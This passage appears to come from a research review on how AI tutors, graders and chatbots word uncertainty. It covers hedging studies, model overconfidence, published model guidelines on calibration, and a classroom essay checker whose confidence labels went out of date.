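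A pupil who reads "You might want to check this" has good reason to take it as a polite way of saying the answer is wrong. If the answer was right and the system was only unsure, the pupil may abandon a correct idea, as some students did in the Illinois study after their correct answers were marked wrong. The confusion gets worse if the software also hedges verdicts it is sure of. A pupil who has seen "This might not be quite right" on ten plainly wrong answers will reasonably assume that the next answer to get that message is wrong too.

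Hedging can help learners, though. The conversations came from 12 pairs of American teenagers aged 12 to 15, who took turns tutoring each other in algebra for an hour a week over five weeks. Half the pairs were friends and half were strangers. According to Raphalen and colleagues, Madaio and colleagues found in 2017 that students in these sessions who had little rapport with their tutors tried more problems and solved more of them correctly when the tutors hedged instructions. Hedging made no difference in closer pairs.

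This is weak evidence that the hedges themselves helped. The tutors chose when to hedge, and among those with little rapport, only the ones who were confident in their tutoring hedged more. Those confident tutors may have been better tutors anyway. Other studies found that some tutoring programs with a polite style improved motivation and learning under certain conditions, but they tested politeness as a whole rather than hedges alone.

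The tutors in the 2017 study hedged instructions, such as "I think you have to add ten to both sides". A system can do the same while still making its verdicts reflect how sure it is. If it is sure that a pupil is wrong to write that the metal spoon is colder than the wooden one, it can say so plainly and hedge only its instruction about what to do next.

- Weaker: "This might not be quite right. You may want to look at it again."
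- Better: "This is incorrect, because both spoons are at the same temperature. You could start by thinking about how warm your hand is."

Here "could" softens the suggestion, and the verdict has no hedge. Words such as "probably" and "may" then appear in verdicts only when the system is unsure.

Even with that rule, some readers will misunderstand. Raphalen and colleagues had to relabel part of their data because the earlier coders had counted nearly every clause with "just" or "would" as a hedge, including "I would kill you!". Hedging conventions also differ between languages and cultures. A learner reading feedback in a second language may miss the doubt in "this looks correct", and "the automatic check is not sure" would be clearer.

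### When hedging becomes evasive

A system can also hedge so much that the learner gets no usable feedback. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk in language learning, where several wordings are often acceptable and the cause of a mistake is hard to see. It draws on an early evaluation of leading AI models with L2-Bench, a set of tests for AI systems that teach languages. The paper describes types of failure but doesn't measure how common each one is.

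Feedback can fail by being evasive, but it can also fail by giving a definite diagnosis when several are plausible and each would need different teaching. For example, a learner who writes "Yesterday she go to the market" may not know the past form of "go", may not have understood that the context calls for the past tense, or may have overlooked agreement between subject and verb.

- Overconfident: "You don't know the past tense of 'go'."
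- Evasive: "There may be some issues with the verb here, depending on what you meant."
- Better: "'Go' should be 'went', because this happened yesterday. The automatic check can't tell whether the tense or the word itself was the difficulty. How would you finish 'Yesterday they ___ (walk) home'?"

A learner who answers "walked" knows that "yesterday" calls for the past tense and probably had trouble with the irregular form "went". One who answers "walk" probably needs help with the tense. The system can be certain that "go" is wrong while having little idea why the learner wrote it. The evasive message makes the mistake sound as uncertain as its cause, so the learner doesn't even find out that the verb needs changing.

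Knight and colleagues leave open how an evaluator could tell fitting uncertainty from evasiveness, and they don't report observing evasive hedging. An evaluator could partly answer this question by comparing how often a system hedges at different levels of confidence. If it hedges 90 of 100 verdicts with a confidence above 0.9 and 95 of 100 below 0.7, the hedges give learners almost no information. If the counts are 5 and 80, the hedges are informative, provided the confidence scores are reliable. Li, Song and colleagues tested a chatbot that would fail this check because it expressed uncertainty in every answer.

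An evaluator can also ask whether a message could turn out to be wrong, as "Probably correct" and "'go' should be 'went'" both could. A message like "There may be some issues, depending on what you meant" can't be wrong because it makes no claim that anyone could check.

Knight and colleagues also warn that correcting every small error can make learners anxious and hide what matters most. Too many hedges could have the same effect. If an essay has six slightly doubtful points, the learner should probably see a hedge only on the one or two that could change the overall judgement.

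### The wording models choose by themselves

If a designer doesn't specify how to word uncertainty, the language model uses the wording it learned in training. In 2023, models mostly didn't hedge. Zhou and colleagues asked 284 multiple-choice questions of nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2. With an ordinary prompt, no more than 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt.

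When the researchers asked for such expressions or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers included a phrase of certainty and 14% a phrase of doubt. Confident answers were right 53% of the time and doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but it was far too confident, since 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the stage of training that uses people's ratings of answers. Before that stage, the GPT and Llama models they examined used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, and afterwards the reverse was true. They also examined a publicly available reward model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On average, it gave plain statements a score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In sets of human ratings, people chose texts with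 phrases of doubt 9% less often than plain texts, so training on these ratings teaches a model to leave such phrases out.

These results describe models that are now three years old. The companies that make them have since asked for more candour in their published rules. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

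The new Spec, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found similar in practice to the previous version, also covers ambiguous requests. By his summary, a model should cover the possible meanings if it can and seek clarification as needed. The equivalent for a feedback system would be to respond to both readings of "lets the heat out" or to ask the pupil which one was meant.

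Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long document, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, about the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It rejects being helpful in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". It also calls for calibrated uncertainty, including admitting ignorance where relevant, and rules out deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people. It therefore treats overconfidence and evasiveness as separate faults, as Knight and colleagues do.

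A company's models may not follow the rules it publishes for them. In Artificial Analysis's tests, current models differed widely in how often they guessed when they lacked the facts, so a designer can't assume that a model will indicate when it is unsure. Knight and colleagues cite an argument by OpenAI researchers that common training methods still reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Even if the hedge comes from a fixed table, the designer still has to review the text around it. A language model that writes the rest of the message may follow "Probably correct" with "Great work, you've got this!", which leaves the pupil little reason to check the answer. In the prompt, the designer should give the model the confidence band and forbid praise that assumes the answer is right. The designer should then read a sample of complete messages, because checking the hedge alone would miss the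 contradiction.

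## Whether people rely on hedged answers when they should

A good hedge lowers people's acceptance of wrong output and leaves their acceptance of right output nearly unchanged. If both fall by the same amount, the hedge has only made people distrust the system. These invented figures show the difference:

| Version | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
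| Hedges that spread general distrust | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Hedges that work | 77% | 45% | 32 points |

The gap between how often people accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones shows how well they tell the two apart. To measure it, researchers have to know which verdicts were wrong and count acceptances of each kind separately. A survey of trust can't measure the gap, and neither can the overall acceptance rate, which falls in both of the lower rows. Most experiments that counted them separately tested adults on tasks other than learning, so they are indirect evidence about feedback.

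### Medical questions with an unsure search engine

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four randomly assigned groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose questions so that it got four right and four wrong.

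One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The hedges were added at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
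|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (same answer by coincidence) | 74.2% |

Compared with the unhedged AI, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same direction, but not significantly. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person wording works better. People wanted to use the system less when it hedged in the first person. They were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's own limitations (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal hedges), while readers of the impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. This supports naming the automatic check as the source of the doubt.

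Later papers disagree about whether accuracy improved. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, write that the hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, whereas the original paper reports an improvement. This is probably because the original paper makes two comparisons. People whose AI sometimes hedged in the first person were right 8.9 percentage points more often than people whose AI never hedged. Within the group whose AI hedged, people were right about equally often on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%). A system that sometimes hedged in the first person therefore did improve accuracy, but not only on the hedged answers.

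An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the questions had only two possible answers, the acceptance rates follow from the accuracy figures:

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
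| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

First-person hedges come closer to passing the test. In the group that saw them, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by 3.0. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance by 15.2 and 11.7 points, which mostly reflects general distrust. The first-person group was also more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge, which is why comparing hedged and unhedged answers within that group showed such a small effect.

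The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was right. They still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones because they gave people a reason to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, and searching revealed some of the mistakes. The same hedge would help a learner much less if they couldn't look anything up or checked the answer against a mistaken belief.

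The benefit also depends on how often the system is wrong, and this AI was wrong half the time. Suppose a system hedges 100 answers, of which 80 are right. At the rates above, first-person hedges would stop people from accepting about 2.4 right answers and 1.7 wrong ones. Impersonal hedges would stop them from accepting 9.4 right answers and 3.0 wrong ones. When a system is usually right, random hedges therefore stop people from accepting more right answers than wrong ones.

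### Hedges placed on the mistakes

Hedge targeting is how closely hedges coincide with wrong outputs. Poelitz and colleagues tested its effect with recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person sees a target pattern made of four pieces and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI chooses from 24 similar-looking pieces that the person can't see. When the AI, GPT-4.1, reported a move, it often just repeated the person's description, which didn't show whether it had picked the right piece.

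The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, who took the role of the person giving instructions. For each move, the participants rated how likely it was to be right and chose whether to go on, tell the AI to change the piece, ask it to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right, so a careful participant should have accepted few of them.

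Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges chosen by the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Default message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

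With the default message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. People who had asked for a clockwise spiral could easily see the mistake when the message described an anticlockwise one. This gives some support to the Illinois practice study's untested proposal that feedback on a passing answer should name what the grader gave credit for, which can be done without a confidence score.

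Hedges on the mistakes cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, but also cut acceptance of right moves by 5 points. People then made decisions about as good as those made by people who could see the board. The evidence for this further gain is weaker than the evidence for the gain from the description, because the fall in acceptance of wrong moves only just reached statistical significance.

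The researchers knew which moves were wrong and put hedges only on those. No working system could do this, because a grader that could identify its wrong verdicts would correct them instead of hedging.

### Hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty

The fourth version in the table is closer to what a designer could build. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. A message got a hedge if the entropy, or spread, of those probabilities was above 1.34, slightly less than the value for an even split between four pieces. They chose this threshold so that hedges would be about as common as mistakes were in the full set of moves.

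Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by 7. Neither change was statistically significant, but a good hedge should lower acceptance of wrong moves more than right ones. The AI's doubt was poorly matched to which moves were wrong, though people did notice it. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at 57 out of 100, compared with 86 for the description alone.

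Of the 42 moves that got a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. On these moves, the model's confidence separated right from wrong no better than chance. Its confidence did somewhat better on the full set of moves, as did the confidence of newer models. Even there, a rule that hedges the more uncertain half of a model's moves would hedge 57% to 68% of the wrong ones and 41% to 48% of the right ones.

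Further tests suggest why the signal was so weak. Vaguer instructions raised both the model's errors and its uncertainty. Surrounding the intended piece with look-alikes raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the uncertainty. The model had switched to a look-alike, with almost as much confidence as it had shown for the right piece. A grader that mistakes one idea for a similar one could likewise give a confident verdict with no hedge.

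### The cost of poor targeting

Most practice systems are right far more often than this puzzle player, which makes badly placed hedges more expensive. Suppose a system sends 100 messages, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. It puts hedges on 20 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. These counts are invented. The acceptance rates below come from the puzzle study, comparing the description alone with the hedges chosen by the AI's own uncertainty:

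| Messages | Number | Acceptance rate without and with hedging | Change in messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a hedge | 20 | 87% → 49% | −7.6 |
| Right, no hedge | 60 | 69% → 72% | +1.8 |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 10 | 57% → 41% | −1.6 |
| Wrong, no hedge | 10 | 56% → 62% | +0.6 |

Hedges stop people from accepting about 7.6 right messages and 1.6 wrong ones. People also accept 0.6 more unhedged wrong messages, so overall they accept about one fewer wrong message. After counting the small gain in accepted unhedged right messages, people accept nearly six fewer right messages for each wrong one they avoid.

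These figures are rough. Only about 42 people saw each version, and none of the changes in acceptance that the researchers tested was statistically significant. They did not separately test the largest change, which was for correct messages with a hedge. The calculation also assumes that people would react to hedges the same way if the system were right 80% of the time.

The last row of the table suggests that when a system hedges some messages, readers may assume it is sure of the rest. They are then more likely to believe an unhedged mistake than they would be if the system never hedged. Marvin's players in the capitals game similarly relied on plain statements almost as often as on confident ones.

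However, the evidence that unhedged mistakes gain credibility is mixed. When the researchers hedged only wrong moves, acceptance of the remaining wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%. In the medical experiment, acceptance of unhedged wrong answers fell in the first-person group but not in the impersonal group. Hedges may make people more careful in general, more trusting of whatever lacks a hedge, or both, and these studies are too small to tell which effect is stronger.

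The same rates can be used to estimate how accurately a system would have to target its hedges. Hedging ten wrong messages prevents 1.6 wrong acceptances, and hedging one right message loses 0.38 of a correct acceptance. The gains and losses balance when the system hedges about four right messages for every ten wrong ones, but in the example it hedged twenty. A system that hedges half of its wrong messages would therefore have to hedge no more than about 5% of its right ones, compared with 25% in the example.

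Current graders are probably closer to the example than to that target. GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated of the seven models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, gave a right verdict higher confidence than a wrong one only 66.8% of the time. With confidence scores of that quality, catching half of the wrong verdicts would mean also flagging roughly a quarter of the right ones.

Whether hedging is still worthwhile depends on what people do when they don't accept a message. The illustrative losses from the cost rule are 3 for a wrong pass that the learner accepts and 0.3 for an unnecessary check. If learners respond by checking, hedging in the example prevents a loss of 1.0 × 3 = 3.0 and adds a loss of 5.8 × 0.3 = 1.7, so it is worth doing despite the poor targeting. If they instead abandon their right answers, each one adds a loss of 1, the same as a false fail. The added loss is then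 5.8, and the hedges do more harm than good.

In the puzzle study, the AI's own hedges did not lead people to undo more moves. With the hedges, people would have told the AI to change the piece in 17% of cases, compared with 18% with the description alone. The share who would have given a more specific instruction rose most, from 11% to 19%, while the share who would have asked the AI to explain or verify its move rose only from 8% to 10%. But these people were judging an AI's move in someone else's game. A student who reads that their own answer may be wrong has more at stake and may abandon a right answer, as some did after false fails in the Illinois practice study.

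Designers can't rely on users' impressions to choose between versions either. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the interaction smoothest with the default message (4.1), which gave them no way to notice mistakes. The version with hedges on wrong moves scored 3.3, and the one with a visible board scored 3.0.

### Confidence scores and what people can add

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, saw information from an AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. Some also saw the AI's well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

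People used the AI's confidence scores sensibly. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score switched to the AI's prediction more often than people who didn't see it. When confidence was below 60%, they seemed to switch slightly less often. People who saw no score switched about equally often at every level of confidence. But final predictions were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

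Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both the people and the AI. When the AI was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so switching to its answer offered little benefit. When it was unsure, they were right to doubt it, but their own predictions were no better. Each combination of conditions had only nine people. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which confidence scores did improve people's performance at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions.

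A pupil can help when the doubt comes from ambiguous wording, because only the pupil knows what they meant by "lets the heat out". If the doubt arises because the question is conceptually hard, the pupil, like the workers with the census records, may be no more able than the software to resolve it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a chart of how much each fact about a person had contributed to the prediction. They hoped the chart would help people spot doubtful cases, but it made no difference. Only nine people saw the charts, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision, and so give users confidence they shouldn't have. A stated reason for a hedge carries the same risk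 if a language model invents it afterwards.

Displayed confidence can also raise people's confidence in their own answers by more than it raises their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a language model's answer with its stated confidence, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 points to about 15. Being surer of a wrong answer could be worse for a learner than getting no help, because it removes the reason to recheck it.

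The way doubt is displayed may change how readily people accept answers without helping them judge which ones are right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking doubt in a language model's answers. People who saw doubt marked on individual words or word fragments agreed with the model more and were surer of their own answers than people who saw it marked on larger units, which the paper calls relations. In every version, people were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the size of this difference did not vary significantly with the format.

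### Hedges over repeated use

All these experiments lasted a single session, whereas a class may use the same software for a year. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated the earnings, so the uncertainty affected their income. The drivers used it on up to seven days within two weeks.

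The plain version gave a single estimate for each hour and for the week. Another version gave the estimates as ranges, from a bad week to a good one. A third gave the same ranges with hedged wording. It described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, while the others used "it is estimated that you will earn".

Chen and colleagues define reliance as a driver continuing to use the tool at least as much the next day. Adding hedged wording to the ranges lowered daily trust from 3.5 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 but did not significantly change reliance. Drivers trusted this version least of all, but relied on it significantly more than on the plain version.

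The result is a good example of trust and reliance diverging, but it is fragile. The researchers counted a driver who stopped answering the surveys as not relying on the tool, and more drivers dropped out of some versions than others. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished all seven days. The hedge was also mild. Because the study did not separate good recommendations from bad ones, it can't show whether the drivers relied on the tool when they should have.

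A clearer finding is that drivers relied on the tool more after days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which people's acceptance of a model's output depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. In the second Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues told players after every round whether the answer was right, and players learned to follow the hedges almost perfectly.

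Drivers know by the evening what they earned, but a pupil whose wrong answer was accepted may not find out for weeks, and may never connect the later mistake with the earlier verdict. Pupils would therefore need another way to learn how much to rely on "probably correct". For example, a teacher could show the class whether last week's hedged verdicts were right.

### What people do in ordinary chats

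People may pay less attention to hedges outside experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. About three quarters of the replies were to a claim or recommendation the user could have checked. A language model classified each of these replies as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it with a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

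When an answer had uncertain wording, people checked or challenged it slightly more often relative to accepting it. The ratio of checking to accepting replies was 10% higher than for answers without such wording, and the ratio of challenging to accepting replies was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, the first ratio was 8% higher but the second was 14% lower.

These differences are far smaller than the effects in the experiments, though the two aren't directly comparable. The conversations don't show which answers were wrong, so the study can't show whether people did the extra checking on wrong answers. Chatbots may also hedge more on hard questions, which people might have checked anyway. The study counts users as accepting an answer if they looked it up elsewhere and carried on without mentioning it, so it probably misses some of the checking that hedges prompt.

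Scrutiny also varied greatly between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users checked or challenged answers at least 71% of the time. Features of an answer, including its hedges, predicted the user's next reply only slightly better than chance. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted it better, though still not well. A class will probably include some students who check nearly everything and others who check almost nothing, and the wording of a hedge may have little effect on either habit.

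### Experiments with learners

Orgill and colleagues ran a trial closer to classroom conditions. They chose some of their 155 programming students at random to receive information about the GPT-4 grader. Besides the general sheet, these students saw a note on each exercise giving the number of real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and the share it had marked correctly, so they could compare its reliability across exercises.

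On a scale from −2 to 2, students who got the information rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 for the others. The information did not change how willing they were to have the grader mark their exams (0.78 and 0.84), and about the same share of each group complained that it was too strict. Telling students that a grader makes mistakes can evidently reassure them, perhaps because they were also told that it was about as accurate as human graders.

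A note about the grader's accuracy on an exercise is not a hedge on the mark for a particular answer. If the grader is right on 85% of answers to an exercise, every student sees 85%, including the student whose unusual wording makes a mistake much more likely. The researchers also did not count how often students accepted wrong marks, so the trial can't show whether the information helped anyone notice a wrong mark.

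Two other experiments with learners also leave this question unanswered. The Tokyo maths tutor made no mistakes, so the warned pupils had none to catch. The statistics chatbot that Li, Song and colleagues tested hedged every answer, so its hedges couldn't point learners to its mistakes.

To measure targeting, researchers would need to randomly assign learners to at least three groups. One would see plain verdicts, another would see hedges on the verdicts with the lowest confidence, and a third would see the same number of hedges placed at random. The third group is needed because the medical experiment found that hedges can help just by prompting people to check. If learners did equally well in both hedged groups, using the confidence score to place the hedges would have added nothing.

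The researchers would then count how many false passes learners corrected, how many deserved passes they left alone, and how well they later answered a similar question without feedback. False passes are rare, so the trial would need many students. At the Illinois exam's rate of about 6 in 100 verdicts, 300 students answering ten questions each would produce about 180 false passes, or 60 per group. If a hedge raised the share of false passes that learners corrected from 30% to 50%, that would be only 12 more corrections per group, so the trial could detect a large benefit but would probably miss a modest one.

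## A classroom case: an essay checker that showed its confidence

In most of the experiments on hedges, adults judged an AI's answers in a single session. PyrEval, an essay checker, is a rare example of software that showed schoolchildren its confidence in its feedback on their work. Science teachers in the American Midwest used it over several years with eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14.

The pupils spent about three weeks designing a roller coaster with an online simulation and then wrote an essay explaining the physics. PyrEval checked each essay for six ideas and returned a checklist, with a green tick for each idea it found and a question mark for each one it didn't. A column headed "My Confidence" showed whether its confidence in each result was high, medium or low. The pupils then revised and resubmitted their essays.

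The column was added because of problems with an earlier version of the checker, which 264 pupils used (Puntambekar, Dey and colleagues, 2023, *Examining the Effect of Automated Assessments and Feedback*). That version looked for 15 ideas, had trouble with sentences longer than 25 words and gave feedback that pupils found hard to use. The confidence column was meant to help pupils understand that the new feedback was imperfect (Puntambekar, Gnesdilow and colleagues, *AI-Human Partnership to Help Students Write Science Explanations*). A pupil who saw a tick with low confidence could make sure that the idea was really in the essay.

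The question mark was a hedge. A cross would have meant that the idea was missing, but pupils were supposed to take a question mark as a reason to check whether they or PyrEval had missed something. The tick was not hedged, although it was slightly less reliable on the first drafts that researchers checked, where 74% of the ticks were right compared with 77% of the question marks.

### How PyrEval matched sentences to ideas

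PyrEval, which doesn't use a large language model, splits an essay into clauses and turns each one into a vector, a list of 100 numbers that represents its meaning. Five model essays provide five wordings of each idea, which PyrEval converts in the same way. It then computes how similar each clause is to the five wordings, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A clause with an average similarity above about 0.5 becomes a candidate for that idea. An algorithm then picks the combination of candidates that covers the ideas best, which biases PyrEval towards finding an idea rather than reporting it missing.

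*How Well Can You Articulate that Idea?* (Sheikhi Karizaki, Gnesdilow and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of clear and unclear matches. A clause stating that energy cannot be created or destroyed had a similarity of 0.71 to the law of conservation of energy and fell below the cut-off for every other idea. A muddled clause about potential energy at the top of the drop scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on four ideas, so PyrEval could easily have matched it to the wrong one.

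Other answers scored just below the cutoff. In *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* (Kim, Passonneau and colleagues, 2025), one pupil wrote that energy "can't be gained or lost in a closed system". Human raters accepted this as the conservation law, but its similarity score was 0.49, so PyrEval did not count it.

These similarity scores could have helped show how close each decision was, but pupils never saw them. The research team based the confidence labels on how often PyrEval had been right about each idea in 39 of the previous year's essays, and rated each idea "High", "Medium" or "Low". Every pupil therefore saw the same label beside an idea, whatever they had written and whether PyrEval had given a tick or a question mark. For example, the conservation law was labelled "High" both for a clause that scored 0.71 and for one that scored 0.49.

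### Confidence labels that went out of date

The researchers later checked PyrEval's verdicts on the first drafts and revisions of 60 pupils from the following year. The labels are those on the sample checklist that Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues published:

| Idea | Label | Verdicts right, 39 earlier essays | Verdicts right, 120 later essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A higher drop gives more potential energy | Medium | 77% | 63% |
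| 2. Potential energy becomes kinetic energy on the way down | High | 82% | 59% |
| 3. Total energy is potential plus kinetic energy | Low | 69% | 72% |
| 4. Energy is conserved | High | 90% | 89% |
| 5. The first drop must be higher than the hill | Medium | 72% | 87% |
| 6. A heavier car has more energy | High | 85% | 77% |

Of the six ideas, PyrEval was least accurate on Idea 2, which was labelled "High", and second most accurate on Idea 5, which was labelled "Medium". Its average accuracy was about 75% on the "High" ideas, 75% on the "Medium" ones and 72% on the "Low" one, so the labels were almost no help to the new pupils in deciding which verdicts to doubt. The labels were slightly more useful on first drafts alone, where the averages were 77%, 75% and 67%.

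Part of the problem was that the labels were based on only 39 essays. PyrEval had been right about idea 5 in 28 of them and about idea 3 in 27, so a single essay separated "Medium" from "Low". With so few essays, chance can easily shift a percentage by 12 points in either direction, but the 23-point drop on idea 2 is probably too large to be due to chance. The team had also used the same 39 essays to choose PyrEval's settings, which would tend to make it look more accurate on them than on new essays.

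Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues suggest that PyrEval did well on ideas 4 and 5 because pupils express them in distinctive words, such as "destroyed" and "initial drop". The other ideas share words like "potential", "kinetic" and "energy". This overlap helps explain why some ideas are harder to detect, but not why accuracy on idea 2 fell from one year to the next.

A teacher who was using PyrEval for the third year noticed similar shifts without any statistics. *The Role of Teacher Framing in Shaping Student Agency*, by Kim, Ha and colleagues, draws on recordings of the teacher's lessons. The teacher told the class that the conservation law had been among the previous year's best topics but now had some of the most question marks, and couldn't explain the change. The teacher also said that PyrEval "really struggles with mass", although the sample checklist had rated that idea "High".

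Question marks also became less reliable after revision, though the label beside them stayed the same. The published percentages imply that PyrEval gave 105 question marks on the 60 first drafts, of which 24 were wrong, and 47 on the revisions, of which 21 were wrong. A pupil who still had a question mark after revising therefore had nearly an even chance of having included the idea.

Any displayed confidence can go out of date like this, because it is a measurement of how the system did on particular answers. A designer who uses fixed labels should re-mark a sample from each new group of learners, with separate figures for passes and fails and for first drafts and revisions. If the differences between labels disappear in the new sample, the labels should go too. The wording can also reveal where the figure came from:

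- Weaker: "My Confidence: High."
- Better: "On last year's essays, this check was right about 8 times in 10 for this idea."

The second message would still have been too optimistic for idea 2, but a pupil or teacher could at least see that it described other people's essays.

A confidence score for each sentence would avoid some of these problems, but it would need testing too. A high similarity doesn't guarantee a correct match. One long essay that PyrEval assessed inaccurately had about ten times as many matches with a similarity of 0.70 or above as an essay of average length that it assessed well. Clauses in the least accurately assessed essays were candidates for 1.73 ideas on average, compared with 1.63 in the others, which is too small a difference to be much use as a warning.

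The quality of the writing was no better a guide to PyrEval's mistakes. In *The Impact of Middle School Students' Writing Quality*, Gnesdilow, Dey and colleagues tested eight features of the same 60 pupils' essays, including sentence length and how well the ideas were connected. Together, they did not significantly predict how many mistakes PyrEval made. Kim, Passonneau and colleagues similarly found that PyrEval recognised 90% of the ideas in sentences with nonstandard grammar, and traced its misses to other causes. That figure covers only ideas that were in the essays, so it leaves out false passes.

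### Which marks pupils acted on

Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, examined what the 60 pupils did about PyrEval's mistakes. A false positive here means a false pass. The pupils knew the feedback could be wrong and had instructions to consider the confidence column when deciding what to revise. They had also spent two lessons discussing PyrEval's verdicts on sample essays.

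PyrEval made 360 judgements on the first drafts, six for each pupil, and 91 were wrong. Of these, 67 were false passes and 24 were false fails. The researchers compared the two drafts sentence by sentence to see which ideas each pupil had added or changed:

| Mark on the first draft | Number | Pupil revised that idea |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark, idea missing | 81 | 58 (72%) |
| Question mark, idea present (false fail) | 24 | 22 (92%) |
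| Tick, idea missing (false pass) | 67 | 15 (22%) |
| Tick, idea present | 188 | Not reported |

The first row follows from the published total for all question marks. Pupils revised after most question marks, deserved or not. The higher rate for false fails may be due to chance, or pupils may have found it easier to reword an idea than to add one they had left out. Rewording may still have been useful, because some of these sentences were unclear.

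Pupils left 52 of the 67 false passes unchanged. A tick gives no reason to revise, and a pupil with two question marks will naturally start with those. The number of question marks fell by more than half between drafts, but the number of false passes rose from 67 to 72. Most of the 72 were probably left over from the first draft.

The low revision rate doesn't prove that pupils ignored the confidence column, because following it would have helped them very little. If their labels matched those on the sample checklist, 41 of the 91 mistakes were on ideas marked "High" and only 20 were on the idea marked "Low". A pupil who rechecked every "Low" verdict and trusted the rest would have missed 71 of the mistakes.

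Every pupil saw the column, so we can't tell whether pupils would have revised fewer false passes without it. The study also doesn't report how often pupils revised ideas that were correctly ticked. If that figure was also about 22%, the 15 revisions after false passes were probably part of general rewriting and not a sign that pupils had spotted the mistake.

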